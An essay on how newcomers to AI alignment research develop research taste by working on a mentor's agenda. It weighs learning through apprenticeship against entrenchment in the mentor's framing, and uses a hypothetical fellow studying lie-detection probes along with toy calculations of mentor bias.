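# Learning to choose research problems in AI alignment by extending a mentor's agenda

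## Research taste and a newcomer's first project in alignment

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they don't. Many worry most about future systems more capable than their human supervisors, because current training methods depend on people being able to tell good behaviour from bad.

Most newcomers to AI alignment start by spending some months on a question that a more experienced researcher offers them. People disagree about whether this teaches newcomers to find good questions of their own, a skill that researchers call taste.

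### What taste covers

Research taste is the judgment that guides open-ended research decisions, above all which problem to work on. Some people use the term only for choosing problems. Chris Olah, who studies the internals of neural networks and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, defines it in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) roughly as the ability to choose good problems. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind and has supervised more than twenty papers, uses the term more broadly in *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025). He also includes noticing which odd result deserves a closer look, designing an experiment that distinguishes between two explanations, and seeing which claim a set of messy findings supports.

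The broad definition is more useful here, as long as we split it by how quickly feedback comes. Tactical judgment is about which experiment or analysis to do next. Suppose a researcher has trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, to detect when the model is lying. The probe scores 95%, so she could next try it on harder examples or check whether it merely reacts to the word "not". If she runs the check, she will know by evening whether it was worth running.

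Strategic judgment concerns which problem or direction to pursue, for example whether detecting lies from a model's activations is worth a year of work. Feedback on these choices takes months or years, if it comes at all. Olah estimates that a researcher gets only a few real tests of her ideas a year. Even a successful paper on lie detection would leave open whether the probe works on the systems she is worried about. Trehan and Chopra (2026) similarly note in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* that people doing open-ended research have to pick a direction before they have any reliable short-term measure of success. A researcher can therefore become very good at tactical judgment while learning almost nothing about strategic judgment.

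### Where a first problem comes from

Senior researchers mostly work within a research agenda, a connected set of problems and methods together with a reason why solving those problems would help. A newcomer extends an agenda by doing a project whose question and value follow from it.

Newcomers often enter AI safety research through MATS, a fellowship programme that places them with mentors for about three months. *Applying to MATS* (January 2026) reports that the programme has had over 500 researchers and more than 100 mentors since late 2021. About three quarters of fellows stay on for a funded extension of six to twelve months. Applicants choose among "streams", each run by one or more mentors around their own agenda, and MATS compares the process to applying to PhD supervisors.

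Streams vary a lot in how much of the problem the fellow chooses. In the autumn 2026 round, the mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks say they will assign the direction and leave fellows "significant tactical freedom", which is almost exactly the split above. Anthropic's mentors pitch projects in the first week (fellows can pitch too), give fellows about a week to try some out, and then match people to projects. The primary mentor remains the main decision-maker on key milestones. One biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude to scope their own project, subject to his agreement.

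Doctoral advisers differ in the same way. In *An interview with Bernard Teissier* (2026), the mathematician recalls that he introduced students to a topic but kept no list of thesis problems, and did not want them to share his current obsessions. In a company, the research question usually comes from a team lead's plans. Anthropic runs a separate fellows programme whose participants investigate some of the company's highest-priority safety questions. Accepting such a question can also help a newcomer's career, because employers currently prefer people who can advance an established agenda, according to *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*.

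Nanda recommends relying on a mentor for the research problem in a first project or two. A hypothetical newcomer, Hanna, illustrates how much else the mentor provides. She is a physics graduate who joins a stream on lie detection.

A newcomer joins a mentor who thinks that the main danger from advanced AI is a model that deceives its overseers, and that the best way to detect the deception is to look at the model's activations. He reached both views years before she applied. In the first week he offers her three questions, and she chooses to test whether a probe that detects false statements of fact also detects when a model is hiding a mistake in its own code. He had already rejected dozens of other ideas without showing them to her. He also chooses the model and the dataset, because he knows which ones would waste a month.

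After that, Hanna writes the code, decides what to run next, and brings her results to a weekly meeting. In week five, her probe fires while the model is writing dialogue for a villain. She assumes this is a bug, but her mentor thinks it is the most interesting thing she has found and tells her to drop the rest of the plan. In week nine, she wants to test four more models, and he tells her to stop and write up her results. He decides what the paper will claim and that the baseline the probe has to beat is simply asking the model whether it lied.

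During the extension she proposes her own follow-up, testing whether the probe detects that the model is trying to mislead someone or only that the text is false. The idea came from the villain episode. Her mentor would have preferred something else, but she argues for hers and he agrees. This time she chooses the question, the data and when to stop, and she notices for herself which anomalies matter.

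That is a real gain, but Hanna still assumes that deception is the danger, that the activations are where to look, and that progress means a better probe. Such assumptions about what the problem is, which methods suit it and what counts as progress make up a framing. Hanna inherited hers from her mentor, and neither project tested it.

### Two claims about what happens next

The argument for extending a mentor's agenda starts from how little feedback beginners get. A beginner who picks her own problems gets perhaps two or three real tests a year, and when a project fails she often can't tell whether the idea was bad or she carried it out badly. On a mentor's agenda, someone has already removed most of the hopeless ideas, so failures are easier to interpret. She can ask why her mentor chose a question, and learn from how her mentor rates the ideas she proposes. She also gets to know the material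 well enough to see what the next question might be. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026), which is mostly about researchers delegating work to AI agents, attributes taste to having seen enough work up close to know what is good. The strongest version of the argument is that someone who begins this way will later choose better problems, even outside the mentor's agenda, than an equally able person who chose her own from the start.

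The opposing claim starts from what Hanna's two projects had in common. Working inside an agenda gives a researcher plenty of feedback on choices within its framing, but hardly any on the framing itself. Suppose Hanna stays for six years. By then her tools, her reputation and most of her colleagues belong to the same programme, and she is an excellent judge of questions about probes. If probes turn out to be the wrong approach, she is badly placed to notice, and she mistakes good questions from other agendas for poor questions about probes. Olah warns that a researcher's taste is likely to owe a lot to her adviser and collaborators, and that many people start on a problem more through circumstance than by decision and then find it hard to move on. The strongest form of the claim is that working on an agenda for a long time makes a person's later choices worse than they would otherwise have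 been, even after the mentor is gone.

By then Hanna would need independent judgment, meaning she could assess a direction on grounds other than her mentor's approval and depart from his view when those grounds required it. She could still agree with him, as long as she could say what would change her mind. The people who run MATS worried early on that scholars would defer to their mentors. *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023) describes telling scholars to "download but don't defer" to their mentors' models, and requiring each scholar to write a plan that names the threat she is working on and how the project would help. Several scholars had switched mentors when their interests diverged. The plan at least makes a newcomer write the framing down, though she can do that fluently without having doubted any of it.

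The two claims sound like opposites, but they can both be true if learning comes early and entrenchment comes late. A toy calculation helps here. Suppose that after $t$ years on the agenda the benefit to a person's problem choice is $A(1 - e^{-t/\tau})$, which rises steeply and then levels off, while entrenchment costs a steady $c$ per year. The net effect is

$$N(t) = A(1 - e^{-t/\tau}) - ct,$$

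and, provided $A > c\tau$, it peaks at $t^* = \tau \ln(A/c\tau)$. Take the made-up values $A = 10$, $\tau = 1$ year and $c = 1$. The best length of apprenticeship is then about 2.3 years, with a net benefit of 6.7. Three months and eight years both come out at about 2, for opposite reasons: at three months more time with the mentor would help, and at eight years it would hurt. Someone who studies fellows and someone who studies long-serving deputies could report contradictory effects of an extra year and both be right.

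All of this depends on the assumed shape of the curves. If a newcomer's first framing sticks within weeks, most of the harm happens at the start and a short apprenticeship won't prevent it. If strategic judgment takes ten years of slow feedback to build, the benefit may still be growing when the toy model shows it as flat. Apprenticeships also vary considerably in length. A MATS fellow who takes the full extension spends around fifteen months in the programme, while a doctorate commonly takes four to six years.

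### What would count as evidence

Fellowships mostly publish figures about output. *Applying to MATS* lists more than 160 papers and 7,800 citations, and says about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. Anthropic reports that over 65% of the 200-odd people in its fellows programme have published work from it. These figures are decent evidence that the programmes produce people who can finish research, but poor evidence about problem choice, because the mentor often chose the problem, or at least the shortlist. Hanna's first paper largely reflects her mentor's taste. Citation counts are even harder to interpret. Trehan and Chopra point to earlier research on science which found that they reflect the visibility of authors and labs, the prestige of venues and network effects more than quality, and a newcomer who publishes with a well-known mentor gets some of that visibility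 without having earned it.

Better evidence would come from the problems the newcomer chooses once the mentor has gone and nobody has to approve them. Useful details would include how far these problems are from his, why she chose them, and how people with no stake in his agenda judge the results. Distance from his agenda isn't enough by itself, since she may stay close because he was right or move away because a grant paid her to. Her choices would also need to be compared with those of similar people who trained differently, because mentors pick their fellows, and the people they pick might have chosen good problems anyway. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), an applicant puts the MATS acceptance rate at around 5 to 8%.

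Scoring these choices is difficult even in ordinary machine learning. Trehan and Chopra took recent papers and paired a next step that the authors recommended with a plausible one from a similar paper. In a small pilot, ten people made 95 choices between such pairs and picked the authors' recommendation 58 times, or 61%, compared with 50% expected by chance. With so few people this is only suggestive, but people don't seem to agree on which step is better. Checking whether a choice matches what the field did next doesn't solve the problem. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark that tests how well AI agents anticipate a research community's later choices, comes with an explicit warning that a high match does not imply better research. The same caution applies to former students, since a score of that kind would reward Hanna for choosing what everyone else chose.

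Choosing a problem is harder in alignment because researchers disagree about what the central problem is. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that it is supervision, since people won't be able to reliably supervise models that surpass them, and treats this as a machine learning problem that can be studied with ordinary experiments. *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay from December 2024, is much more pessimistic about ordinary incentives, arguing that they lead most of the field to work on what is easy, whether or not it is valuable. *Disagreements about Alignment* denies that alignment follows the standard scientific method and concludes that researchers may not agree on which agendas could work at all. *The Neglected Approaches Approach* suggests that the dominant agendas may be local maxima, better than similar approaches but worse than some very different ones.

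This strengthens both claims. A newcomer working alone in such a field has even less to correct her than a beginner elsewhere, so she needs a guide more, but there are also fewer results that could overturn the guide's framing. Experiments on current models help, though people disagree about how far the results carry over to much stronger ones. A colleague who shares the mentor's view might think Hanna chose her problems well in her six years of later work on probes, while a researcher who thinks that reading activations will fail on the systems that matter might consider that work careful but aimed at the wrong problem. Any study that asks experts to grade her choices would need graders from several agendas and would have to report how far their grades differ.

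## How a mentor's judgment could become a newcomer's own

When Hanna's probe fired on the villain's dialogue, her mentor immediately thought the result was worth pursuing. He could give her a reason if she asked, but that reason might not be what prompted his judgment. The case for apprenticeship begins with people like him, who judge well but can only partly explain how.

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, called this tacit knowledge, meaning skill that its holder can't fully put into words. Shapin's *An Example of the Good Life* gives two everyday examples. Nobody can write instructions that would let a non-cyclist simply read them and ride off, and we can pick out a familiar face in a crowd without being able to say what we recognised. Polanyi thought scientific research was full of such skill. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he argued that an apprentice still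 learns it by watching and copying a master, picking up the rules of the craft without noticing. These include some that are "not explicitly known to the master himself" (quoted in Gulick's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*).

Judging a research idea is most like what Polanyi called connoisseurship, the skill used to assess a wine or read an X-ray. A radiologist can list some of the things she looks for, but a student who memorised the list would still miss tumours.

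There is decent evidence that laboratory science involves skills like this. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied laboratories trying to copy a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. Anyone who had already built one could put together the simpler version in a few days. In the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*, he recalls that the journals contained very good information on how to build the laser, but that everyone who relied on the articles alone failed. The people who succeeded had all spent time in a laboratory with a working laser. Collins also found that a middleman who hadn't built the laser himself couldn't pass the skill on.

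Collins chose to study a laser partly because it either works or it doesn't. His study shows that some scientific skills need personal contact, but a choice of research problem has no such test, so the study doesn't establish whether choosing problems is one of those skills. He thought the lesson also applied to theoretical work, but admitted that he didn't know how to study that directly.

In *Situated Learning* (1991), as summarised in New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning*, Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger argue that people learn by gradually becoming members of a working community and absorbing its ways of acting. They call this legitimate peripheral participation, in which the newcomer does a small part of the real work. Lave had studied tailors in Liberia, whose apprentices began by sewing on buttons, a simple task that let them look over a finished pair of trousers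 as a tailor would. Explicit teaching may matter surprisingly little. *Stories from "Situated Learning"* retells another of the book's cases, in which midwives in Yucatán move from small tasks to full practice over many years, and teaching doesn't seem to be central to how they learn.

Hanna starts with small jobs, like running the probe on one more dataset, where a mistake loses her an afternoon. But Lave and Wenger also say that a newcomer needs broad access to the work of full members, and for Hanna that means attending the meetings where her mentor decides what to drop.

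In a longer passage that Veritas Journal's *Polanyi on Tradition and Authority* reproduces, Polanyi says that only someone who imitates another person uncritically, at least to that extent, can absorb the hidden rules. An apprentice who does that will presumably absorb the master's errors too. Alignment researchers advise newcomers to be much less submissive, and much less patient than the midwives.

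### Verdicts as labelled examples

Polanyi cited an experiment in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise by twitching a muscle so slightly that they couldn't feel it. They had learned from feedback to do something they could not have described. But they could hear right away whether they had succeeded, while someone choosing research problems may wait months to find out.

Nanda argues that there is a way around that wait. He compares a researcher's intuition to a neural network that starts out poorly tuned and needs many varied examples. Someone who learns only from her own projects is like a system trained by reinforcement learning, which acts, waits, and occasionally gets a reward. A mentor's verdicts are more like the data in supervised learning, where each example is labeled with the answer. Hanna can get a verdict on one idea in two minutes, and ten verdicts in a meeting.

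The labels are sometimes wrong. Nanda says that his own recommendations have a decent hit rate and that experienced researchers are often fantastic at this but not flawless. A rough calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose half of all ideas are good, and Hanna wants to learn whether some feature of an idea, such as having a clear baseline to beat, goes with being good. Her mentor labels a fraction $p$ of ideas correctly, and his mistakes fall at random. Those mistakes shrink the correlation she is looking for by a factor of $2p - 1$, so to see it equally clearly she needs about

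$$\frac{1}{(2p-1)^2}$$

verdicts for each real outcome. If he is right 70% of the time, that is about six. A hundred verdicts a year would then teach her as much as sixteen real tests, when on her own she might get two or three. If he is right only 55% of the time, she needs a hundred verdicts to match a single real test and would be better off running her own projects. All this assumes that his mistakes are scattered. If he always errs in the same direction, more verdicts will only make her surer of the error.

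Nanda also describes how newcomers can get more out of each verdict. Before asking her mentor a question, the newcomer predicts his answer and his reasons. If he says something else, she finds out what he knew or noticed that she didn't. Then she restates his argument in her own words and asks what she has missed, repeating this until he agrees with her version. Nanda calls this last step one of his most effective tactics for learning from people.

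Hanna could have used it in week nine, when she wanted to test four more models and her mentor told her to stop. Suppose she had predicted that he would settle for two more, because reviewers like to see several. He instead answers that the paper claims only that such a probe can work, and one model is enough to show that. She paraphrases, "So you'd add models only if the claim was about models in general?" Almost, he says, but he would also add one if he had a specific reason to expect it to behave differently. She now has a rule she can apply without him, whereas just following the instruction would have taught her that he doesn't like running extra models.

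This fits awkwardly with Polanyi, since a paraphrase can only capture what the mentor manages to say. Nanda would probably answer that the prediction step also trains intuition, just as people in the noise experiment learned without knowing what they were doing. He treats intuition as one part of taste, alongside explicit understanding of the subject and a sense of what the field needs, and thinks newcomers can get much of the explicit part from papers and conversation. He also warns that people usually become confident in their ideas long before the ideas deserve it. Several people he has mentored got over this by watching an idea they loved fail. His advice comes from his experience as a supervisor, and he doesn't compare people who made predictions with people who didn't.

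Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* rests on the same reasoning about scarce feedback. He accepts that substitutes for the feedback from trying an idea are worse, but hopes to get orders of magnitude more of them. One of his exercises is to interview other researchers about how they pick problems and what their big picture is, because papers rarely mention it. In the exercise most relevant to apprenticeship, the newcomer lists research ideas, a mentor she respects rates each from 1 to 10, and they discuss their disagreements. Olah presents the exercises as a rough note by someone who is "hardly an expert", and says they seem to have helped him and the occasional person he has managed.

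### Ten ideas and two sets of ratings

Suppose Hanna tries the rating exercise halfway through her first project. She writes down ten ideas and rates them herself before her mentor does.

| Idea | Hanna | Mentor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the probe's score from 95% to 98% with a bigger classifier | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Work out why the probe fails on twelve odd transcripts | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Write a careful definition of lying for language models | 7 | 3 | 4 |
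| Train a model to evade the probe and see if it still lies | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Build a live display of probe scores | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Repeat the villain test on larger models | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Try the probe in other languages | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Clean up the dataset and publish it | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Test the probe on half-truths | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| See whether people can spot the same lies | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 23, so the mean gap is 2.3 points. Two people picking numbers at random would differ by 3.3 on average, so Hanna and her mentor agree somewhat. Her average rating is 5.8 and his is 5.3, so the difference isn't simply that she is more generous. Most of the gap comes from the top three rows.

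She learns the most from her mentor's response to the bigger classifier. He explains that nobody would do anything differently if the probe scored 98%, because the open question is whether it detects lies or something that tends to accompany them. The same reason counts against dozens of other ideas she might have had for raising the score. She learns nearly as much from his response to the odd transcripts. She had thought of working on them as tidying up, but he thinks they are the only cases where two explanations of the probe predict different things.

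She learns less from asking about the definition of lying. He says he has never seen a project like that go anywhere, and when she presses him he can't add much. He might be drawing on twenty failures, or he might just dislike philosophy. He also knows of a recent result that makes the evasion idea easier to carry out, which lets her correct one rating and perhaps one or two others. The half-truths idea is also worth asking about, even though they both gave it an 8. Hanna liked it because nobody had done it, which is a poor reason, and he liked it because a statement can be true and still mislead.

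The mean gap is a crude score. If Hanna had rated every idea 5, the gap would have been 1.9, so she would have scored better without distinguishing between the ideas at all. Even a real improvement is easy to misread. Suppose she and her mentor rate ten new ideas three months later, and the gap has fallen to 1.2. She has become better at judging ideas the way he does, but we can't tell from the ratings whether his way is right, because nobody has tried the ideas.

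She would benefit from writing down both her own rating of each idea and her guess at his. If she rates the definition of lying 7, guesses that he will say 3, and he says 3, she understands him and disagrees. If she rates the bigger classifier 8 and expects him to do the same, his 2 is a surprise. Over the months, her guesses should get closer to his ratings, but her own ratings need not. MATS similarly tells scholars to learn how their mentors think without deferring to them.

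Another of Olah's exercises is a check that doesn't depend on the mentor. Someone who brainstorms seriously has tens or hundreds of ideas for each one she tries, so other people will eventually publish some of the rest. Hanna can then compare what happened with both ratings. This is slow, and the results are skewed because people are more likely to publish ideas that worked.

Some of the researchers who replied to Olah think that mentors' opinions do harm. Christian Szegedy said that he made most of his research errors when he listened to mentors he respected, and that everyone had at first called most of his best ideas useless or uninteresting. Sergey Gorbunov advised students not to listen to established researchers because they have agendas of their own, though he noted that this could also be used against his own advice. Olah saw a lot of truth in Szegedy's point but warned of survivorship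 bias, since we hear from people whose unpopular ideas succeeded. Szegedy could still be right in a way that the calculation above doesn't capture, because a mentor who is right about 70% of ideas might misjudge most of the few that would have mattered.

### Why work on the agenda

Getting a mentor's ratings takes an hour, while a project on the mentor's question takes three months, so extending an agenda is justified as a way to learn only if the project teaches something that talking with the mentor doesn't.

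Working on the project lets Hanna see how her mentor's judgments turn out, whereas in a rating session she only hears his verdict. He says the villain episode is worth a month, she spends a month on it, and they both see what came of it. She collects a small record of how his hunches turn out, including the bad ones, on work she knows in detail.

She also gets to those outcomes sooner. Her mentor has already checked that the data exists, that the model is small enough to run and that somebody will care about the answer. With a question of her own, she might take two months to discover that her model hardly ever lies without prompting. If her own questions take eight months to produce a clear result and inherited ones take three, in two years she could get three results from her own questions or eight from inherited ones. For the same reason, Nanda recommends that beginners choose projects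 where they can test intermediate claims quickly.

Olah also thinks that taste can't develop without familiarity with the material, and he describes people who try to find the perfect problem before doing any hands-on work. He suggests helping with someone else's project in the area, which teaches a newcomer a lot without committing them to it for years. He is less keen on students adjusting their own interests to suit an adviser, because they tend to end up with compromises and get little chance to build taste. He advises them either to move to another group or to adopt their group's interests for a while and try to choose well within them. On that view, a newcomer who joins a stream should take its agenda seriously while they are there.

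The ideas a mentor rejected may be the most valuable thing a newcomer can inherit, and the easiest for her to miss. Hanna's mentor rejected dozens of ideas before he offered her three, all of them reasonable. If she only ever sees the ideas he kept, she can't learn where the boundary lies, like a classifier trained only on positive examples. Published papers have the same gap, since researchers seldom write up projects they abandoned early. Her mentor remembers why he rejected his ideas and could go through them with her in an afternoon, but he has no particular reason to do it unless she asks.

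### What undergraduate researchers learned

If participation is enough, people who spend long enough in a laboratory should begin to help choose its questions. Thiry and Laursen (2011), in *The Role of Student-Advisor Interactions in Apprenticing Undergraduate Researchers*, looked at how far students get. They interviewed 73 undergraduates from four research programmes at two American universities, for 40 to 80 minutes each. Just over half the students worked in biology or bioengineering. Students with at most two semesters of research counted as novices, and those with at least three semesters and a summer counted as experienced.

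Part of the analysis sorted students' comments about intellectual help by how demanding the task was. For novices, 54% of these comments concerned basic knowledge of the project, and 43% concerned applying techniques and analysing data. For experienced students, the shares were 34% and 60%. The most demanding category, which includes developing research questions, designing studies and judging the merit of ideas, made up 3% of novices' comments and 6% of experienced students'.

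That looks like a tailor's apprentice moving from sewing buttons towards making trousers. One experienced student described first following standard recipes without questioning them, "because I was barely absorbing everything". Later, the same student was asking how the supervisor knew that a particular time or amount was best, which resembles the habit Nanda describes. But choosing research questions hardly appears, even among students with more than a year in the laboratory.

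What students learned also depended on who supervised them. Graduate students supervised 42% of the students, the head of the laboratory 27% and postdoctoral researchers 21%. The graduate students mostly helped with procedures and everyday work, while the heads of laboratories explained how a project fitted into the wider field. One novice said that his graduate supervisor taught him things like pouring gels, and called the head of the laboratory "more of a vision-type lady". Graduate supervisors may resemble Collins's failed middlemen, because a graduate student who is still working on her adviser's question can teach an undergraduate to run the experiment but may never have chosen a question herself.

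Still, Thiry and Laursen say that students' previous research experience consistently mattered most, so the supervisor wasn't the biggest factor. They found few differences by gender, ethnicity, programme or university. Their percentages count comments, not people, so students who talked more count for more. They had no comparison group and started from Lave and Wenger's theory, so the interviews can illustrate learning by participation but can't test it against a rival explanation. They also didn't track which problems the students later chose.

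A broader review of 60 studies, published in *Science*, points the same way. According to The Transmitter's *How to build a better scientist*, the review found that undergraduates mostly deal with graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, who concentrate on technical skills and tend not to coach complex reasoning. Students needed at least 18 months to reach the stage of analysing data, interpreting findings and devising research questions, which is longer than a MATS fellowship with its full extension. The comparison is a bit unfair, since undergraduates fit research around their courses and fellows usually arrive knowing more, but it suggests that three months of participation alone won't get many people as far as choosing questions.

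Sometimes supervisors held students back directly. Around 10 to 15% of Thiry and Laursen's students reported a gap in any given kind of support. One had entered data but never made the graphs, because her supervisor did that on her own computer. Another's supervisor was always present and wouldn't let her repeat a procedure alone after she had got it wrong. Both students did real laboratory work but couldn't practise what they needed to learn next. Lave and Wenger describe a similar failure among apprentice supermarket meat cutters. In some shops, the apprentices worked at a wrapping machine where they couldn't see the experienced cutters at work.

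A newcomer to alignment can easily end up at the wrapping machine, because her mentor usually chooses the problem before she arrives. If Polanyi is right that she learns by watching, the mentor has to make some of his choices in front of her. He might show her the list of rejected problems, or think aloud about two follow-up projects before he knows which he prefers. She also has to make choices of her own before she hears his. Thiry and Laursen suggest that supervisors ask students what they make of competing interpretations or disputes about method, even when the students don't know enough to answer correctly, because they learn from finding out why they were wrong. According to The Transmitter, the review recommends that students run small projects of their own, which can be parts of larger ones.

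All of this takes time that the mentor could spend getting the paper finished. If he lets Hanna spend a week on an idea he expects to fail, she uses a twelfth of a three-month fellowship and may end up with less to show for it than a fellow who did as he was told.

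## How the same training could fix a mentor's framing in place

When Hanna's mentor rated her ten ideas, he sounded equally sure of the verdicts he could explain and the ones he couldn't. She can't use his confidence to decide which verdicts to rely on, so she needs another way.

Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists from rival schools, worked on that problem together. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, while Klein had studied people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders, who usually think of a single plan, imagine how it would go, and act on it if they think it will work. The two psychologists expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting a hunch. The environment must be regular enough that cues a person can pick up now predict what happens later, and the person must have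 had an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

Firefighting and neonatal nursing meet both conditions. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't say how they knew. Picking individual stocks fails the first condition, because the price already reflects any useful public information. Long-range political forecasting also fails it, and experts there did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

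Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he could predict how each would do. He kept feeling this even after figures from the officer school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. People often feel sure because their information fits together, whether or not it is any good. Hanna's mentor believes that deception is the danger, that deception shows up in the activations, and that probes can read activations. These beliefs fit together so well that the mentor could feel sure of them even if they were wrong.

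Expertise is also uneven. An auditor who is good at checking what customers owe may be poor at spotting fraud, and neither he nor his clients can easily tell where his skill ends. Kahneman worries about professionals who get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments and carry their confidence over to long-term ones, where feedback is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". A researcher with excellent tactical judgment and untested strategic judgment is in the same position.

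### Which decisions in alignment come with feedback

Suppose Hanna's mentor has supervised thirty projects. When he tells her that a dataset is too messy to use, he is drawing on dozens of datasets he has seen fail, usually within days. When he says that a question will produce a clear result in three months, he is drawing on thirty outcomes, which are some evidence, but not much. He knows less about whether probes will still work on next year's models, because he has seen only a few generations of models. He has no outcomes to show whether probes would catch a model that is smarter than its overseers and knows about the probe.

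*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* gives the usual reason for that last gap. Developers can't test a solution in advance on a system powerful enough to take over the world, and if the solution fails, they won't get another chance.

Plenty of alignment research is easier to check than that. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research*, on handing the work over to AI systems, compares much of this research to ordinary science, where experiments give rich feedback. But he thinks some kinds may be especially hard to evaluate, even compared with other sciences, and that people still have to understand what they are trying to measure. For example, Hanna can test her probe on lies that researchers have trained a model to tell, but she then has to judge how closely they resemble the lies of a future system.

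People can sometimes learn even when feedback is rare. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a regular environment because better play wins more often, even though any single hand can go wrong. Choosing research directions might be like playing one hand of poker a year, in which case a mentor with a long career has learned a little, or like forecasting world politics decades ahead, in which case nobody has learned anything. Their paper cites an earlier review that found real expertise among physicists and mathematicians, but this doesn't settle which comparison is right, because someone can be expert at solving problems without being expert at choosing them.

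Feedback can also mislead. The paper retells the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. A mentor can also make his own predictions come true without noticing. If he expects work on definitions to go nowhere, he may give it to whoever is left over and skip the meetings. If he expects a probe project to succeed, he may give it his best fellow and most of the computing budget. Hanna, who learns by watching how his hunches turn out, would then see them come true because of how he treated the projects, not because he judged them well.

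If her mentor has had no chance to learn which directions matter, neither has she, so this is not an argument for trusting her own judgment instead. Kahneman and Klein give her a reason to be less certain of the mentor's framing, but they don't offer a better framing.

### An error that more verdicts can't remove

The earlier calculation about verdicts assumed that the mentor's mistakes are random. The next example, also with made-up numbers, drops that assumption for some of the mistakes.

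Hanna wants to know how valuable a direction is, measured on some scale. Each project she finishes gives her a reading that is typically off by $s$, so after $n$ projects her expected squared error is $s^2/n$. Her mentor's verdicts scatter by $t$ around his own settled opinion, and that opinion is itself wrong by $b$. If she learns from $m$ of his verdicts, her expected squared error is

$$b^2 + \frac{t^2}{m}.$$

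Take $s = 3$, $t = 1$, $m = 100$ and $b = 1$. The mentor's verdicts leave an error of 1.01. Her own outcomes leave an error of 9 after one project and 1.125 after eight, and become more accurate than the verdicts only at the ninth, when the error falls to 1. If his opinion is off by only 0.5, his verdicts stay more accurate until the thirty-fifth project. With two or three real tests a year, nine projects would take her three to four and a half years, and thirty-five would take at least twelve. A moderately good mentor is therefore a better guide than experience for most of an early career, which again supports apprenticeship.

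| Source of Hanna's estimate | Expected squared error | Her own outcomes do better from |
|---|---|---|
| One mentor, $b = 1$, 10 verdicts | 1.10 | Project 9 |
| One mentor, $b = 1$, 100 verdicts | 1.01 | Project 9 |
| One mentor, $b = 1$, 10,000 verdicts | 1.0001 | Project 9 |
| One mentor, $b = 0.5$, 100 verdicts | 0.26 | Project 35 |
| Two mentors, independent errors, 50 verdicts each | 0.51 | Project 18 |
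| Two mentors, errors correlated at 0.8, 50 verdicts each | 0.91 | Project 10 |

The first three rows show that after ten verdicts she has learned nearly everything this mentor can teach her about the direction. The next 9,990 move her toward his opinion without making her more accurate. A second mentor helps much more. If each mentor's opinion is typically off by 1 and their errors are independent, averaging their opinions halves the expected $b^2$. But two mentors who trained in the same group probably share many of their errors, and with a correlation of 0.8, adding the second removes only a tenth of the expected $b^2$. Career records of former students who had two mentors give some idea of how much this matters in practice.

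Hanna also can't see $b$ from the verdicts. They hardly vary, which she may take to mean that he is reliable. Suppose she has finished three projects and wants to combine their results with his opinion. Given the size of his likely error, she should put about 25% of the weight on her own results. If she judges him only by his consistency, she will put about 0.3% on them, and three disappointing projects will barely change her mind. Kahneman and Klein describe the same trap when they say that evidence that is both flimsy and repetitive tends to make people overconfident.

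She could discover $b$ by comparing what he said with what happened, which works for questions like whether a project will finish on time. But when a direction's value will only show on future systems, $n$ stays at zero, so his verdicts are her only evidence, however large $b$ is.

The illustration overstates how much experience helps, because it treats Hanna's own results as unbiased. If she learned from her mentor what counts as a success, she will score her projects his way, and his error will get into her results too. The ninth project wouldn't correct it then. The illustration is also too pessimistic in holding $b$ constant, since some mentors change their minds and their students hear about it.

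### Staying on an agenda without being persuaded

Some of the agreement that looks like a mentor's influence existed before he met the newcomer. Suppose half the applicants to the lie-detection stream already share the mentor's framing. He accepts 8% of them and 2% of the doubters, because people who share his view write better answers about why the agenda matters. On the first day, 80% of his fellows agree with him. If a survey at the end also found 80% agreement, it could easily be mistaken for evidence that he had persuaded them, even if he hadn't changed anyone's mind. Selection still makes entrenchment worse, because Hanna spends her fellowship among people who see little reason to ask whether probes are a good idea.

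Her skills can keep her there even if she does start to doubt it. Suppose a probe project takes her three months and is worth 6 points. Projects in another area would take just as long and be worth 12, but she would first need five months to learn the methods. Over two years, she could finish eight probe projects worth 48 in total, or switch and finish six projects worth 72, so she ought to switch. But if her funding comes up for renewal after six months, she would have two finished projects by staying and none by switching. So she may stay even if everything she believes about probes is true, and at the next renewal she faces the same comparison.

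Employers' preference for established agendas adds to the pressure. Hanna's two papers and her mentor's reference count most with employers who care about probes. In the discussion under *The Field of AI Alignment*, one researcher says that almost all junior researchers have an incentive to "paper grind" for longer than they should, though they think one good paper is well worth having because it shows that someone can do safety research. The researcher had since stopped paper grinding and was much happier, but says they would have stopped sooner if they hadn't depended on short-term grants that required visible progress.

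This kind of entrenchment needs a different remedy from the kind in the error model. A second mentor might correct Hanna's beliefs, but that would not make it easier for her to spend five months learning. Two years of secure funding would make that feasible, though it would not change her beliefs. The training may also affect more directly which ideas come to mind at all, an effect that psychologists call fixation and have studied in the laboratory.

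### Wentworth on easy problems

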